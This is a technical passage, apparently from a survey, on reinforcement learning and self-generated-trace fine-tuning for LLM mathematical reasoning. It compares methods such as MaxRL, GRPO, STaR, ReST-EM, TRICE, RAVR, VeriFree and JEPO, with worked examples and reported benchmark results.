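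Without a checker, one can take the most common answer among the samples, but the gains are smaller. With thousands of samples per question, the 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model scored 74.0% on MATH-500, compared with 72.4% for GRPO. On AIME 2025, MaxRL scored 26.7% and GRPO 23.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The largest gain was on BeyondAIME, a harder competition set, where MaxRL scored 14.0% and GRPO 7.0%.

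The researchers also counted how many of the 30 AIME 2025 problems each 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly at least once in 4,096 attempts. The starting model and the GRPO model each solved 23, and the MaxRL model solved 27. The MaxRL model solved three problems that neither of the others did, with 15 correct traces in total. This is weak evidence of new ability. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so random guessing would be correct about four times in 4,096 attempts at one problem, or about 12 times over three problems. The researchers add that the other two models assigned very low probability to these 15 traces, but this doesn't show that the reasoning in them is sound.

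Evidence from other groups is more limited. Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, used MaxRL's advantages to train a 3-billion-parameter model that writes formally verified programs. Yang saw no large or consistent difference from GRPO's normalisation in early runs, though these were not a controlled comparison. Khatri and colleagues' large study, covered in the previous section, found little difference between dividing by the standard deviation and not dividing, but it did not test a weighting as steep as MaxRL's.

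### Training for the way the model will be used

A developer who plans to sample k answers and check them all might train for pass@k directly. The weight is then k(1 − p)^(k−1), which falls quickly toward 0 as p rises, whereas MaxRL's weight never falls below 1. With k = 16, a question at p = 0.5 gets almost no weight under pass@k, because at least one of the 16 attempts is already nearly certain to be correct.

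Training for pass@k at a particular k is not necessarily the best way to improve it. In the tests above, PKPO trained for pass@16 but scored lower on it than MaxRL, with 76.7% versus 92.2% on the mazes and 53.6% versus 60.3% on GSM8K. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, PKPO at k = 4, 8 and 16 did no better than MaxRL. The researchers suspect that combining many values of k makes better use of the rewards, but they have not tested this.

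Training for pass@k can also lower pass@1, even though the two gradients point in the same direction for any single question. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute this to the effect that learning one question has on others. Suppose an update raises a hard question's success rate from 0.05 to 0.06 and lowers an easy question's from 0.60 to 0.58. The average success rate falls from 0.325 to 0.320, but the average pass@8 rises from 0.668 to 0.695. The update therefore improves an objective based on pass@8 but lowers expected correctness.

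More generally, Barakat and colleagues measure how well a question's gradient ∇p agrees with the average ∇p over all questions by taking their inner product, which is negative when improving that question tends to lower average success. A small pass@k update lowers pass@1 when the average of these inner products, weighted by k(1 − p)^(k−1), is negative. This happens when the hard questions interfere with the rest. The problem also affects MaxRL, which would favour the update in the example because it raises the average of log p.

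Ousherovitch and Tewari extend this approach to other ways of using a model. They work out the probability that the whole procedure ends in a correct answer, and weight each question by the derivative of that probability with respect to p. For majority voting, they approximate success as receiving at least k of N votes, which gives a weight of

N × C(N − 1, k − 1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(N−k),

where C(N − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 traces from N − 1. If the correct answer needs 6 of 16 votes, the weight is highest at p = 1/3 and practically zero at p = 0.01 and p = 0.9. Majority voting therefore calls for emphasis on questions where the correct answer is close to winning, not on the hardest ones.

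Ousherovitch and Tewari tested this with Mistral-7B on MATH. In one supervised experiment, they trained the model on reference answers without worked solutions. Weighting for pass@64 raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. In a reinforcement learning experiment, weighting for a vote among 4 traces raised the accuracy of a 16-trace vote from 19.2% to 23.0%. Both of these accuracies have a standard error of nearly 2 points, so this gain is less certain.

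### Rewards other than right and wrong

For tasks that give partial credit, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests maximising the logarithm of the average reward. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, instead define a success rate for each threshold between 0 and 1, the probability that a trace's reward exceeds it. Their method, TailRL, maximises the average of the logarithm of this rate over all thresholds. Its gradient is the same series as before, with the expected best reward among k traces in place of pass@k. When rewards are only 0 or 1, TailRL is identical to MaxRL.

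TailRL computes the weights by dividing the credit for each threshold equally among the traces that exceed it. Suppose three traces receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. All three exceed the thresholds below 0.2, so each gets 0.2/3, or 0.067. The better two share the credit for the range from 0.2 to 0.5, which adds 0.15 to each. The best trace gets the remaining 0.5. The weights are therefore 0.067, 0.217 and 0.717, while REINFORCE would use 0.067, 0.167 and 0.333.

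TailRL helps more when good traces are rarer. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained maze models whose starting chance of finding a shortest path ranged from about 1% to 0.01%. At the lowest rates, GRPO and the leave-one-out method failed to learn reliably, while TailRL succeeded. At higher rates, the differences narrowed.

In another test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote slow C++ programs to run faster. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and the speed-up over the original for a correct one, so copying the original scored 1. At the start, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and the leave-one-out method learned to copy the input, with over 98% of their programs correct and an average reward just below 1. TailRL produced more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92, even though average reward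 is what ordinary reinforcement learning aims to maximise. As with the mazes, the weighting kept training from stalling at a poor solution.

### When emphasis on hard questions is unwise

A question can have a low measured success rate because its reference answer is wrong, even if the question isn't hard. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) divides wrong reference answers into two types. Inactive ones never appear in the model's own samples, so every trace earns 0 and the question wastes computation without reinforcing the wrong answer. Active ones sometimes appear in the samples, and training rewards the model for giving them.

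Giving more weight to rare successes makes active errors more harmful. Suppose a model solves a question 95% of the time, but the stored reference is wrong and matches only 2% of the model's answers, so the measured success rate is 0.02. With 16 traces, MaxRL gives this question a weight of about 13, compared with 1.05 for a correctly labelled question with a 95% success rate. GRPO's weights for the same two questions are about 3.6 and 3.3. If exactly one of the 16 traces gives the wrong reference answer, MaxRL assigns it an advantage of +15 and assigns −1 to each of the others, most of which are correct.

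*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) shows that wrong reference answers harm training. Earlier studies had reported good results from data whose annotations were supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found correct answers mixed in. After they removed the correct answers, models trained on the remaining data did 8–10% worse on mathematics tests than models trained on clean data. Proposed improvements to the training algorithm did no better than basic GRPO. These results do not measure how much a steeper weighting adds to the harm, but they give little reason to expect the algorithm to correct for bad labels.

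A checker that accepts some wrong answers at random weakens the emphasis on hard questions. Suppose it accepts 1% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. For a question with a true success rate of 0.001, about 91% of the rewards then go to wrong traces. Random errors at this rate do not reverse the direction of learning, as Rad and colleagues found for GRPO, but they raise the measured success rate to about 0.011, which reduces the maximum likelihood weight from 1,000 to about 90. If the same 1% of traces all earn their reward through one trick, however, MaxRL strongly reinforces that trick because rewarded traces are rare.

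Even with perfect rewards, rare successes give noisy gradients. *RL2ML* studies weights of the form p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives expected correctness and γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood. For a group with K correct traces, the update is the average score of those traces multiplied by a factor that depends on γ and K. When 1 of 16 traces is correct, the factor is 1/16 for γ = 0, 1 for γ = 1 and 8.5 for γ = 2. When all 16 are correct, it is 1 in every case. So values of γ above 1 produce the largest updates when the update's direction depends on a single trace.

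*RL2ML* argues on theoretical grounds that γ = 1 is not always best, and that the right value depends on the test measure, how readily each question's success rate responds to training, and the noise. The experiments described above cover only values of γ up to 1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tried γ = 1/2, which did about 20% worse than MaxRL at pass@2048 on GSM8K. It also tried a weight outside this family, p(1 − p), which favours questions of medium difficulty and did about 30% worse. These results support a strong emphasis on hard questions when the reference answers are reliable, but they leave open whether γ above 1 would help.

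## Fine-tuning on sampled traces that reach the right answer

Supervised fine-tuning needs reasoning traces for the model to imitate, but a dataset of questions and reference answers contains none. The model can generate candidate traces, and a checker can select those that reach the correct answer. Researchers trained language models on such traces before GRPO existed. The methods differ mainly in how they find the traces.

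### The trace as missing data

A hidden variable is a quantity that helps to produce the data but isn't recorded in it. Here the dataset records the question and the answer, and the trace is hidden. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical method from 1977, handles such data by repeating two steps:

1. In the expectation step, use the current model π_old to work out how probable each trace is, given that it ended in the reference answer.
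2. In the maximisation step, train the model to imitate the traces, using these probabilities as weights.

The first step computes q(y) = π_old(y|x) r(y) / p, where r(y) is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one. The second step holds q fixed and maximises Σ q(y) log π(y|x) over π.

The distribution q is the filtered model, the current model restricted to correct traces. For "What is 15% of 80?", its weights are 0.50 for trace A and 0.25 each for B and C. These are the same weights as in the formula for ∇log p, so the maximisation step begins by moving the parameters in the direction of ∇log p.

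With one logit per trace, a complete maximisation step would make the policy equal to q. The success rate would rise from 0.20 to 1 in a single round, and trace C would become five times as probable. More rounds would compute the same weights and change nothing. EM infers which traces could have led to the answer, and the flawed trace C could have done so just as well as B.

### Keeping the traces that succeed

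With a real model, we can draw from the filtered model by rejection sampling, which means sampling traces and discarding those that end in a wrong answer. The Self-Taught Reasoner method in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does this with one attempt per question. It shows the model about ten worked examples, has it write a trace for every training question, and fine-tunes the original model on the traces that end in the right answer. The fine-tuned model then writes the next set of traces.

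STaR uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In the running example, the model would open with "15% is 1.5" and reach the wrong answer, 120, every time. The question would drop out of training even though one random sample in five is correct. Zelikman and colleagues chose greedy decoding because more random sampling produced too many correct answers with bad reasoning, and on addition problems the working eventually became meaningless.

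The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that was weak at mathematics. On GSM8K, it scored 3.1% when prompted with worked examples, 5.8% after fine-tuning to state answers without reasoning, and 10.1% after STaR. The STaR model trained on only 25% of the training questions because it never solved the rest.

Later methods sample many traces per question. One is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, described in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first trained Meta's LLaMA models on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then sampled 100 traces per question. They kept one correct trace for each distinct list of equations and added these to the human solutions. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%.

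The 33-billion-parameter model did not improve, although on average 89 of its 100 traces per question were correct. Those correct traces contained an average of only 2.8 distinct lists of equations per question, compared with 5.3 for the smaller model. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on distinct traces pooled from several models raised its accuracy to 49.3%. Keeping the duplicates made little difference, so Yuan and colleagues conclude that the number of different solutions matters more than the number of samples.

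Their filter also uses a program to check each calculation, not only the final answer, so it would reject trace C, which states that 1.5 × 80 = 12. Removing duplicates changes the weights as well, because A and B would count equally even though A is twice as probable as B under the filtered model.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) presents ReST-EM as a form of expectation-maximization (EM) and applies it to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, the current model writes 32 traces for each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH. A program keeps up to 10 correct traces per question, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on them. Starting again from the original model limits overfitting. In a comparison on programming tasks, restarting gave much better results on a related test than continuing from the previous round's model.

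ReST-EM improved MATH accuracy by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and by 6.3 points for the largest, which reached 41.9% after three rounds. A single round with three times as many traces gave 40.3%, so repeating rounds helped a little. On programming, which had about a third as many training problems, a second round made the test results worse.

Model-written traces also gave better results than human-written ones when Singh and colleagues trained on about 5,000 questions with one solution to each. This may be because the model's solutions were closer to what it would write anyway. Phan suggests a related reason, that imitating a human solution may mostly teach the model the wording, which takes far more information to specify than the reasoning does.

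### Why easy questions dominate

Suppose a program samples N traces for each question and keeps all the correct ones. If a trace has probability p of being correct, the question contributes Np traces on average, so its weight is proportional to p. Since p ∇log p = ∇p, training starts in the direction of ∇p, as in REINFORCE, rather than ∇log p. The remaining difference is that REINFORCE samples from the latest policy, while ReST-EM uses the same traces for a whole round.

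With 32 samples per question, a question with success probability p = 0.9 contributes about 29 traces on average and one with p = 0.05 contributes 1.6, a ratio of 18 to 1. A limit of 10 traces per question reduces this to about 6 to 1. Dividing each trace's weight by the number of successes for its question, as MaxRL does, would remove the imbalance among solved questions. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) describes the weighting by p as a previously unrecognised bias towards easier questions, but Phan had pointed it out in 2023 as a reason to maximise log p.

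Reweighting traces cannot help with a question that has no correct trace. The comparison with human solutions used the 5,000 MATH training questions that the model had solved at least once, which left out about a third of the training set.

### Showing the model the answer

When the model fails to solve a question, STaR uses a step called rationalisation. It puts the reference answer in the prompt as a hint and has the model generate a trace that leads to it. If the new trace ends in the correct answer, STaR removes the hint and adds the trace to the training set, as if the model had solved the question unaided.

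Rationalisation worked well on addition, where one round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from below 1% to 32%. The model could also learn sums of several lengths at once, whereas without rationalisation it had to become good at each length before making progress on the next. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rationalisation raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. It barely helped on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7% and hinted traces covered only 0.5% of the training questions.

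Hinted traces follow a different distribution from the model's unhinted traces filtered for correct answers. Given the answer 12, a model might write "10% of 80 is 8, so 15% is 12", which it would rarely write without the hint. STaR does not correct for this difference. Singh and colleagues left rationalisation out of ReST-EM because, in early experiments, it produced many more traces with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

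### TRICE: one remembered trace per question

Rejection sampling learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails. TRICE, Phan's method, keeps one trace per question in memory and falls back on it. It works as follows:

1. Write and store a first trace for every question. The prompt for this trace can include the reference answer.
2. Pick a batch of questions and sample one new trace for each, without showing the model the answer.
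3. If the new trace is correct, store it in place of the old one. Otherwise, keep the old one.
4. Leave out any question whose stored trace is still wrong.
5. For each remaining question, take the score of the stored trace and subtract β times the score of the new trace. Average the results and update the model.
6. Return to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of Markov-chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a difficult distribution by making random moves that leave the distribution unchanged. Such methods generally accept a move with a probability that depends on how well the new state explains the data compared with the old one. All correct traces explain the reference answer equally well, so TRICE always accepts a correct one. If the model stayed fixed, the stored trace for "What is 15% of 80?" would eventually be trace A half the time and traces B and C a quarter of the time each, as EM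 requires.

A new trace replaces the stored one once every 1/p visits on average, which is 5 visits at p = 0.20 and 100 at p = 0.01. In the GSM8K experiment, training visited each question about 86 times. A question that stayed at p = 0.01 would therefore get less than one replacement on average. The memory would keep that question in training, but the model would keep imitating the same trace.

The subtraction in step 5 is a control variate, a term that averages to zero and cancels some of the noise. The factor β is the fraction of the other usable questions in the batch whose new trace is correct. If the new trace is correct, it is also the stored trace, so its score is multiplied by 1 − β, and these updates shrink towards zero as the model improves. If the new trace is wrong, the update makes it less likely. For example, if β is 0.20, the stored trace is A and the new one is D, then with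 one logit per trace the update to D's logit is −0.60, compared with −0.50 without the control variate.

Phan tested TRICE with a medium-sized PaLM 2 model on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks, most of which had only 150 training questions in this experiment. Phan used prompt tuning, which trains input vectors placed before the question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. STaR, rejection sampling and TRICE all started from examples the model had generated itself. The table gives accuracy in percent for a single greedy answer.

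| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Human-written solutions | not tested | 58.6 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling, 4 traces per question | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without the control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE did best on BIG-Bench Hard, where the control variate accounted for 5 points of its score. On GSM8K, simple rejection sampling beat TRICE by 3.2 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists rejection sampling among the methods that TRICE outperformed. The gap widens to 4.7 points when each model's answer is chosen by a vote among 40 samples. Rejection sampling used a lower learning rate on GSM8K, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the memory.

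STaR's low scores are easier to explain, because by the end of training it had correct traces for 80% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 99% for TRICE. On most BIG-Bench Hard tasks, it had also memorised its traces almost word for word, so each new round reproduced them.

None of these methods can help much if the starting model hardly ever reaches the right answer. On BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic task, TRICE scored 2% when it started from the model's own examples and 59% when it started from human-written ones.

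### A lower bound on log p

Variational inference provides a principled way to learn from answer-guided traces, which could help with such questions. It replaces log p with a lower bound that a program can estimate.

For this derivation, let y be only the working, without the closing line that states the answer. Let z* be the reference answer and π(z*|x, y) the probability that the model states it after that working. Then

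p = Σ π(y|x) π(z*|x, y), summed over all workings y.

Now introduce a proposal q(y|x, z*), a distribution over workings that can depend on the reference answer. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the sum into an average over workings drawn from the proposal:

p = average over q of [π(y|x) π(z*|x, y) / q(y|x, z*)].

Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives

log p ≥ average over q of log π(z*|x, y) − KL(q‖π).

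The first term on the right is high when the workings lead the policy to the reference answer. The second term penalises the proposal for workings that the policy would be unlikely to generate without access to the answer. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence of q from the filtered model, so the bound is exact when q equals the filtered model.

In the running example, suppose each working determines its answer. A proposal that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 gives a bound of −1.61, which is exactly log 0.20. Always writing A gives −2.30, and always writing B or always writing C gives −3.00. The bound is higher for workings that the policy is more likely to write, whether or not they are sound.

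EM also optimises the bound. Its expectation step chooses the best q for the current policy, and its maximisation step chooses the best policy for that q. If both steps are exact, neither can lower the bound, so log p for the training data never falls.

When the proposal differs from the filtered model, weighting each working by π(y|x) π(z*|x, y) / q(y|x, z*) can correct for the difference. Suppose the proposal produces workings A and B 10% of the time each and C 80% of the time. Their weights are then 1, 0.5 and 0.0625, which restore the filtered model's proportions of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

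For long texts, these ratios can vary enormously. Phan tried this approach before settling on TRICE. Most tokens were slightly less probable under the policy than under the proposal, so longer traces usually got smaller weights. As a result, traces got shorter and shorter during training, until some runs produced no reasoning at all.

*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) also objects that a model trained on traces written with the answer in view must later write traces without it, and may get too little practice doing so.

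### Training a proposal on the policy's own successes

Zhou and colleagues train a separate model as the proposal. In pilot experiments, maximising the bound led the proposal to take shortcuts, such as writing the answer into the working, so they reversed the KL divergence. The policy writes traces without seeing the answer, and the proposal, which is given the answer, learns to reproduce the successful traces. The proposal therefore trains on real attempts to solve the question.

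The trained proposal then generates eight traces for each question. Zhou and colleagues weight each trace by the fraction of answers following it that are correct, multiplied by [π(y|x)/q(y|x, z*)]^(1/T), where T is the number of tokens. As in GSPO, taking the root reduces the noise but also removes most of the correction for sampling from q instead of π.

The experiments used about 17,000 mathematics and programming questions, each with a long trace from one of two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview. Zhou and colleagues first trained both the policy and the proposal on these traces, then trained the final model on a mixture of the original traces and the best answer-guided ones. The results therefore measure the effect of adding answer-guided traces to worked solutions, and don't cover training with reference answers alone. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five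 mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Stronger models' traces only | With answer-guided traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.4 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.3 | 58.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.5 | 70.3 | 72.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the stronger models' traces. To test the effect of the hint, the researchers replaced the 4-billion-parameter model's answer-guided traces with traces written without the answer. The average fell to 48.2, below the result for the stronger models' traces alone, so the gain from the answer-guided traces did not come just from more training text.

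### One model in both roles

*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both policy and proposal. The proposal prompt contains the reference answer and instructions to think aloud as if seeing the problem for the first time, without hinting at knowing the answer.

One test used 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all eight attempts, so repeated sampling had produced no correct traces to train on. When given the answers, the model wrote reasoning that GPT-5 judged valid for 28 of the questions.

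Lin and colleagues also prove that seeing the answer makes the model's workings more likely, on average, to lead to it. Let s(y) be the probability that the model states the reference answer after working y, and let μ and Var(s) be the mean and variance of s without the hint. Among workings drawn from the filtered model, the mean of s rises to μ + Var(s)/μ. In the running example, s is 1 for A, B and C and 0 for D and E, so μ = 0.20, Var(s) = 0.16, and the mean rises to 0.20 + 0.16/0.20 = 1.

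The proof applies to the filtered model, and a model with the answer in its prompt is not guaranteed to behave the same way. The proof also measures traces only by how well they lead to the answer, so trace C counts as much as trace A.

The training objective is a modified version of the lower bound. The reward for an answer-guided trace is how much more likely it makes the reference answer than unaided traces do on average, with a minimum of zero. The next section covers rewards of this kind. A KL term, weighted by the same reward, moves the unaided policy towards the most helpful traces. Both terms become zero once the policy does as well without the answer as with it. The model also continues to train on the questions alone.

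The table gives average accuracy in percent on six tests, two on general knowledge and science and four on mathematics. CrossThink-QA is a set of questions from many subjects, and DeepMath contains difficult mathematics problems.

| Starting model and training data | GRPO | *DAPO* | RAVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CrossThink-QA | 43.5 | 42.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DeepMath | 43.3 | 44.3 | 45.0 |
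| Qwen3-4B, DeepMath | 60.1 | 59.5 | 61.1 |

RAVR beats the better alternative in every row, but only by about one point. Its largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.9% after RAVR training on CrossThink-QA and 35.0% after GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 21.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its traces then averaged almost 7,000 tokens, so many probably reached the length limit before giving an answer. Some of the improvement under every method may therefore come from finishing within the limit.

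Even with only 8 traces per question, RAVR matched or beat GRPO with 24 on the two general tests. When Lin and colleagues removed the reward for answer-guided traces, RAVR did worse than GRPO. Removing the training in which the model sees only the question also lowered performance, especially in mathematics, which supports the concern about training only with the answer in view.

### Deriving an answer or justifying it

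A model that can see the answer may attach it to reasoning that leads to a different one. Phan observed this in a trained proposal. Asked about the profit on a renovated house, the proposal calculated a loss of $10,000 and then gave the correct answer, a profit of $70,000. In one run, the KL divergence between proposal and policy was 0.61 over the reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer, so the proposal was reasoning almost exactly as the policy did and then copying the answer.

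In the running example, the policy most often begins with "15% is 1.5". A proposal that started the same way and then copied the answer would produce trace C.

Copying the reference answer into the closing line doesn't help under the two newer methods, because they measure how likely the policy itself is to produce that answer after the working. But a proposal can still put the answer in the last line of the working, and the policy will then probably repeat it. Lin and colleagues' prompt forbids this, and the KL term discourages it if the line is unlikely under the policy, but neither checks whether the line follows from the earlier working.

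Zhou and colleagues train their proposal to imitate only traces written without seeing the answer, which better protects against justifying the answer instead of deriving it. But those traces exist only for questions that the policy has already solved. On the questions that most need a hint, the proposal has no successful attempts to imitate, so it may still justify the answer.

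## Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

When a checker supplies the reward, the model learns nothing from a group of sampled answers that are all wrong, even if their reasoning traces differ in quality. The model might have a 10% chance of giving the correct answer after one trace and almost none after another. Several methods calculate this probability and use it as the reward. They need a reference answer but no checker, so they can also train on questions where no program can compare the model's answer with the reference.

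### Reading the probability off the model

As in the derivation of the lower bound on log p, let y be the working without the closing line, and let z* be the reference answer. The model writes y and stops where its answer would begin. A program then appends z* and runs the model once over the whole text. This gives the probability of each answer token, and the product of these probabilities is π(z*|x, y). The extra step takes little compute because the model does not have to generate the answer token by token.

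Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this probability as the reward and call the method VeriFree. On average, it equals the reward from sampling an answer and giving it 1 if it matches z* exactly and 0 otherwise. For a fixed working y, the expected 0/1 reward is

Σ π(z|x, y) × [1 if z = z*, otherwise 0], summed over all answers z,

and only the term π(z*|x, y) is left. Averaging over workings gives the success rate p in both cases, provided that z* is the only text that counts as correct.

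The probability reward is less noisy than the 0/1 reward. If the model gives the correct answer, 12, with probability 0.9 after a particular reasoning trace, a sampled answer earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so its reward has a variance of 0.09. VeriFree gives this trace a reward of 0.9 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate is also less noisy. The variance of the 0/1 estimate equals that of the VeriFree estimate plus the average variance added by sampling the answer, which can't be negative. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for groups of traces with leave-one-out baselines.

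The benefit is larger when the answer is still uncertain after the working. If most workings practically settle the answer, the reference answer's probability is close to 0 or 1 and there is little noise to remove.

### One part for the working, one for the answer

As before, the success rate is

p = Σ π(y|x) π(z*|x, y), summed over all workings y.

Both factors depend on the model's parameters. Applying the product rule and then ∇π = π ∇log π to each factor gives

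∇p = average over sampled workings of π(z*|x, y) [∇log π(y|x) + ∇log π(z*|x, y)].

The ∇log π(y|x) term makes a chain of reasoning y more likely in proportion to the probability it gives the reference answer z*. The ∇log π(z*|x, y) term is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, placed after the model's own reasoning and weighted by the same probability. Reasoning that makes the reference answer unlikely therefore has little influence on how the model learns to answer.

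VeriFree subtracts a leave-one-out baseline from the weight on the reasoning, which adds no bias because the model sampled that reasoning. It doesn't subtract one from the weight on the reference answer, because the program supplied that answer and a baseline would add bias. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, leaving out the baseline lowered final accuracy by more than 3 points.

Where the program cuts the text also matters. The models in these experiments put their answers between tags, and a tokenizer may merge a tag's closing bracket with the characters that follow. Cutting after the bracket can then produce a token sequence that the model would not have written. Zhou and colleagues cut just before the bracket, and training became unstable when they did not.

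They trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a language model as the checker. The table gives accuracy in percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Starting model | Before training | Model-based checker | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
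| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

VeriFree did about as well as training with a checker, without needing a second model in memory. Zhou and colleagues attribute its faster learning to lower variance, but the comparison does not isolate this cause, because the checker made errors and its reward also included penalties for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length.

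### Taking the logarithm

Another option is to reward log π(z*|x, y), which brings the training closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The gradient is then the average over sampled workings of

log π(z*|x, y) ∇log π(y|x) + ∇log π(z*|x, y).

The answer part now has a weight of 1 after every working, however poor.

This reward does not maximise log p itself. Since p is the average of π(z*|x, y) over workings, Jensen's inequality gives

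log p ≥ average over workings of log π(z*|x, y).

The right-hand side is the general variational bound with the policy itself as the proposal distribution, so the KL term is zero. The two sides are equal only if every working gives the reference answer the same probability.

Suppose the model writes one of two workings, each half the time. The reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after the good one and 0.001 after the poor one. The success rate p is 0.4505, so log p is −0.80. The logarithms of the two probabilities are −0.11 and −6.91, which average −3.51. A model with a success rate of 0.03 after every working would have the same average.

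The log-probability reward can therefore favour a model that is right less often. If every working gave the reference answer a probability of 0.05, the average logarithm would be −3.00, which is better than −3.51, although the success rate would be only one ninth as high. This happens because an occasional working that gives the reference answer almost no probability lowers the average logarithm much more than a good working raises it.

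### JEPO: averaging before the logarithm

Tang and colleagues' method, Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization (JEPO), reduces this problem by sampling n workings and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm:

log [(1/n) Σ π(z*|x, y_i)], summed over the n workings.

The expected value is still a lower bound on log p, but it rises towards log p as n grows. In the two-working example, it is −3.51 for n = 1, −2.15 for n = 2 and −1.21 for n = 4, while log p itself is −0.80. With n = 2, this model already scores higher on the objective than the one stuck at 0.05.

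The next table gives the weight of each score in the gradient estimate when a group of two contains one working of each kind and the baselines are leave-one-out.

| Reward | Good working | Poor working | Answer after good working | Answer after poor working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.0005 |
| Log-probability | +3.40 | −3.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| JEPO, n = 2 | +6.11 | −0.69 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

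JEPO divides a total answer weight of 1 among the workings in proportion to the probability each gives the reference answer, so the good one gets almost all of it. The raw weights of the workings vary widely, and Tang and colleagues rescale and clip them to between −1 and 1 before each update.

JEPO was tested on MATH with Llama 3.1 models, using four traces per question. With the 8-billion-parameter model, JEPO reached about the same test accuracy as reinforcement learning with a rule-based checker, and the version that averages before taking the logarithm did better than the version that doesn't. With the 70-billion-parameter model, JEPO was modestly more accurate than the checker-based method, at about 70%.

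JEPO was more useful on a mixed set of mathematics questions, where the checker could not handle at least 40% of the reference answers. Training with the checker raised the checker's own score faster, but JEPO did slightly better when a language model also judged the answers the checker had rejected, especially on the questions the checker could not handle. A combined method, which used the checker's rewards when at least one trace in a group passed and JEPO otherwise, did well on both measures.

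### Why the answer must stay uncertain

A log-probability reward works only if the model could still give more than one answer after its reasoning. When an extraction function takes the answer from the complete trace, each trace has exactly one answer, so the probability of the reference answer is 1 or 0. Rewarding that probability is the same as using the 0/1 reward, but rewarding its logarithm gives minus infinity when the answer is wrong.

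For "What is 15% of 80?", the complete traces D and E would both receive a reward of minus infinity, making the average minus infinity too. That is a valid lower bound on log 0.20, but it provides no useful training signal. Averaging before taking the logarithm doesn't solve this, because at p = 0.20 a group of four traces has no correct answer 41% of the time.

Stopping before the closing line keeps the reward finite but doesn't always fix the underlying problem, because the working may already contain an answer. In trace D, it ends in "1.5 × 80 = 120". If the model then gives 12 a probability of one in a million, the log-probability reward is −13.8, which mostly reflects how unlikely the model is to contradict its own calculation. The answer part of the gradient also trains the model to write 12 after working that leads to 120.

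Zhou and colleagues raise this objection with an example in which the working arrives at 7 apples but the reference answer is 6. The objection applies fully to the single-trace log-probability reward. JEPO with several traces gives such a working little weight if another trace in the group does better, but the answer weights still add up to 1 when all the traces are poor. Tang and colleagues got the best results on MATH when they multiplied the answer part by 0.01 or less. They suspect that a larger weight makes the model memorise answers regardless of the working.

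These rewards also replace one source of false rejections with another. If the reference answer is "1/2" and the model prefers to write "0.5", the reward does not include the probability of "0.5". Including it would require summing the probabilities of all equivalent texts, which in general can't all be listed. Zhou and colleagues collected some equivalent answers by sampling from a stronger model and checking the results. Training on these as well improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores only slightly, so a single reference text seems a tolerable approximation for short answers.

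### Other functions of the token probabilities

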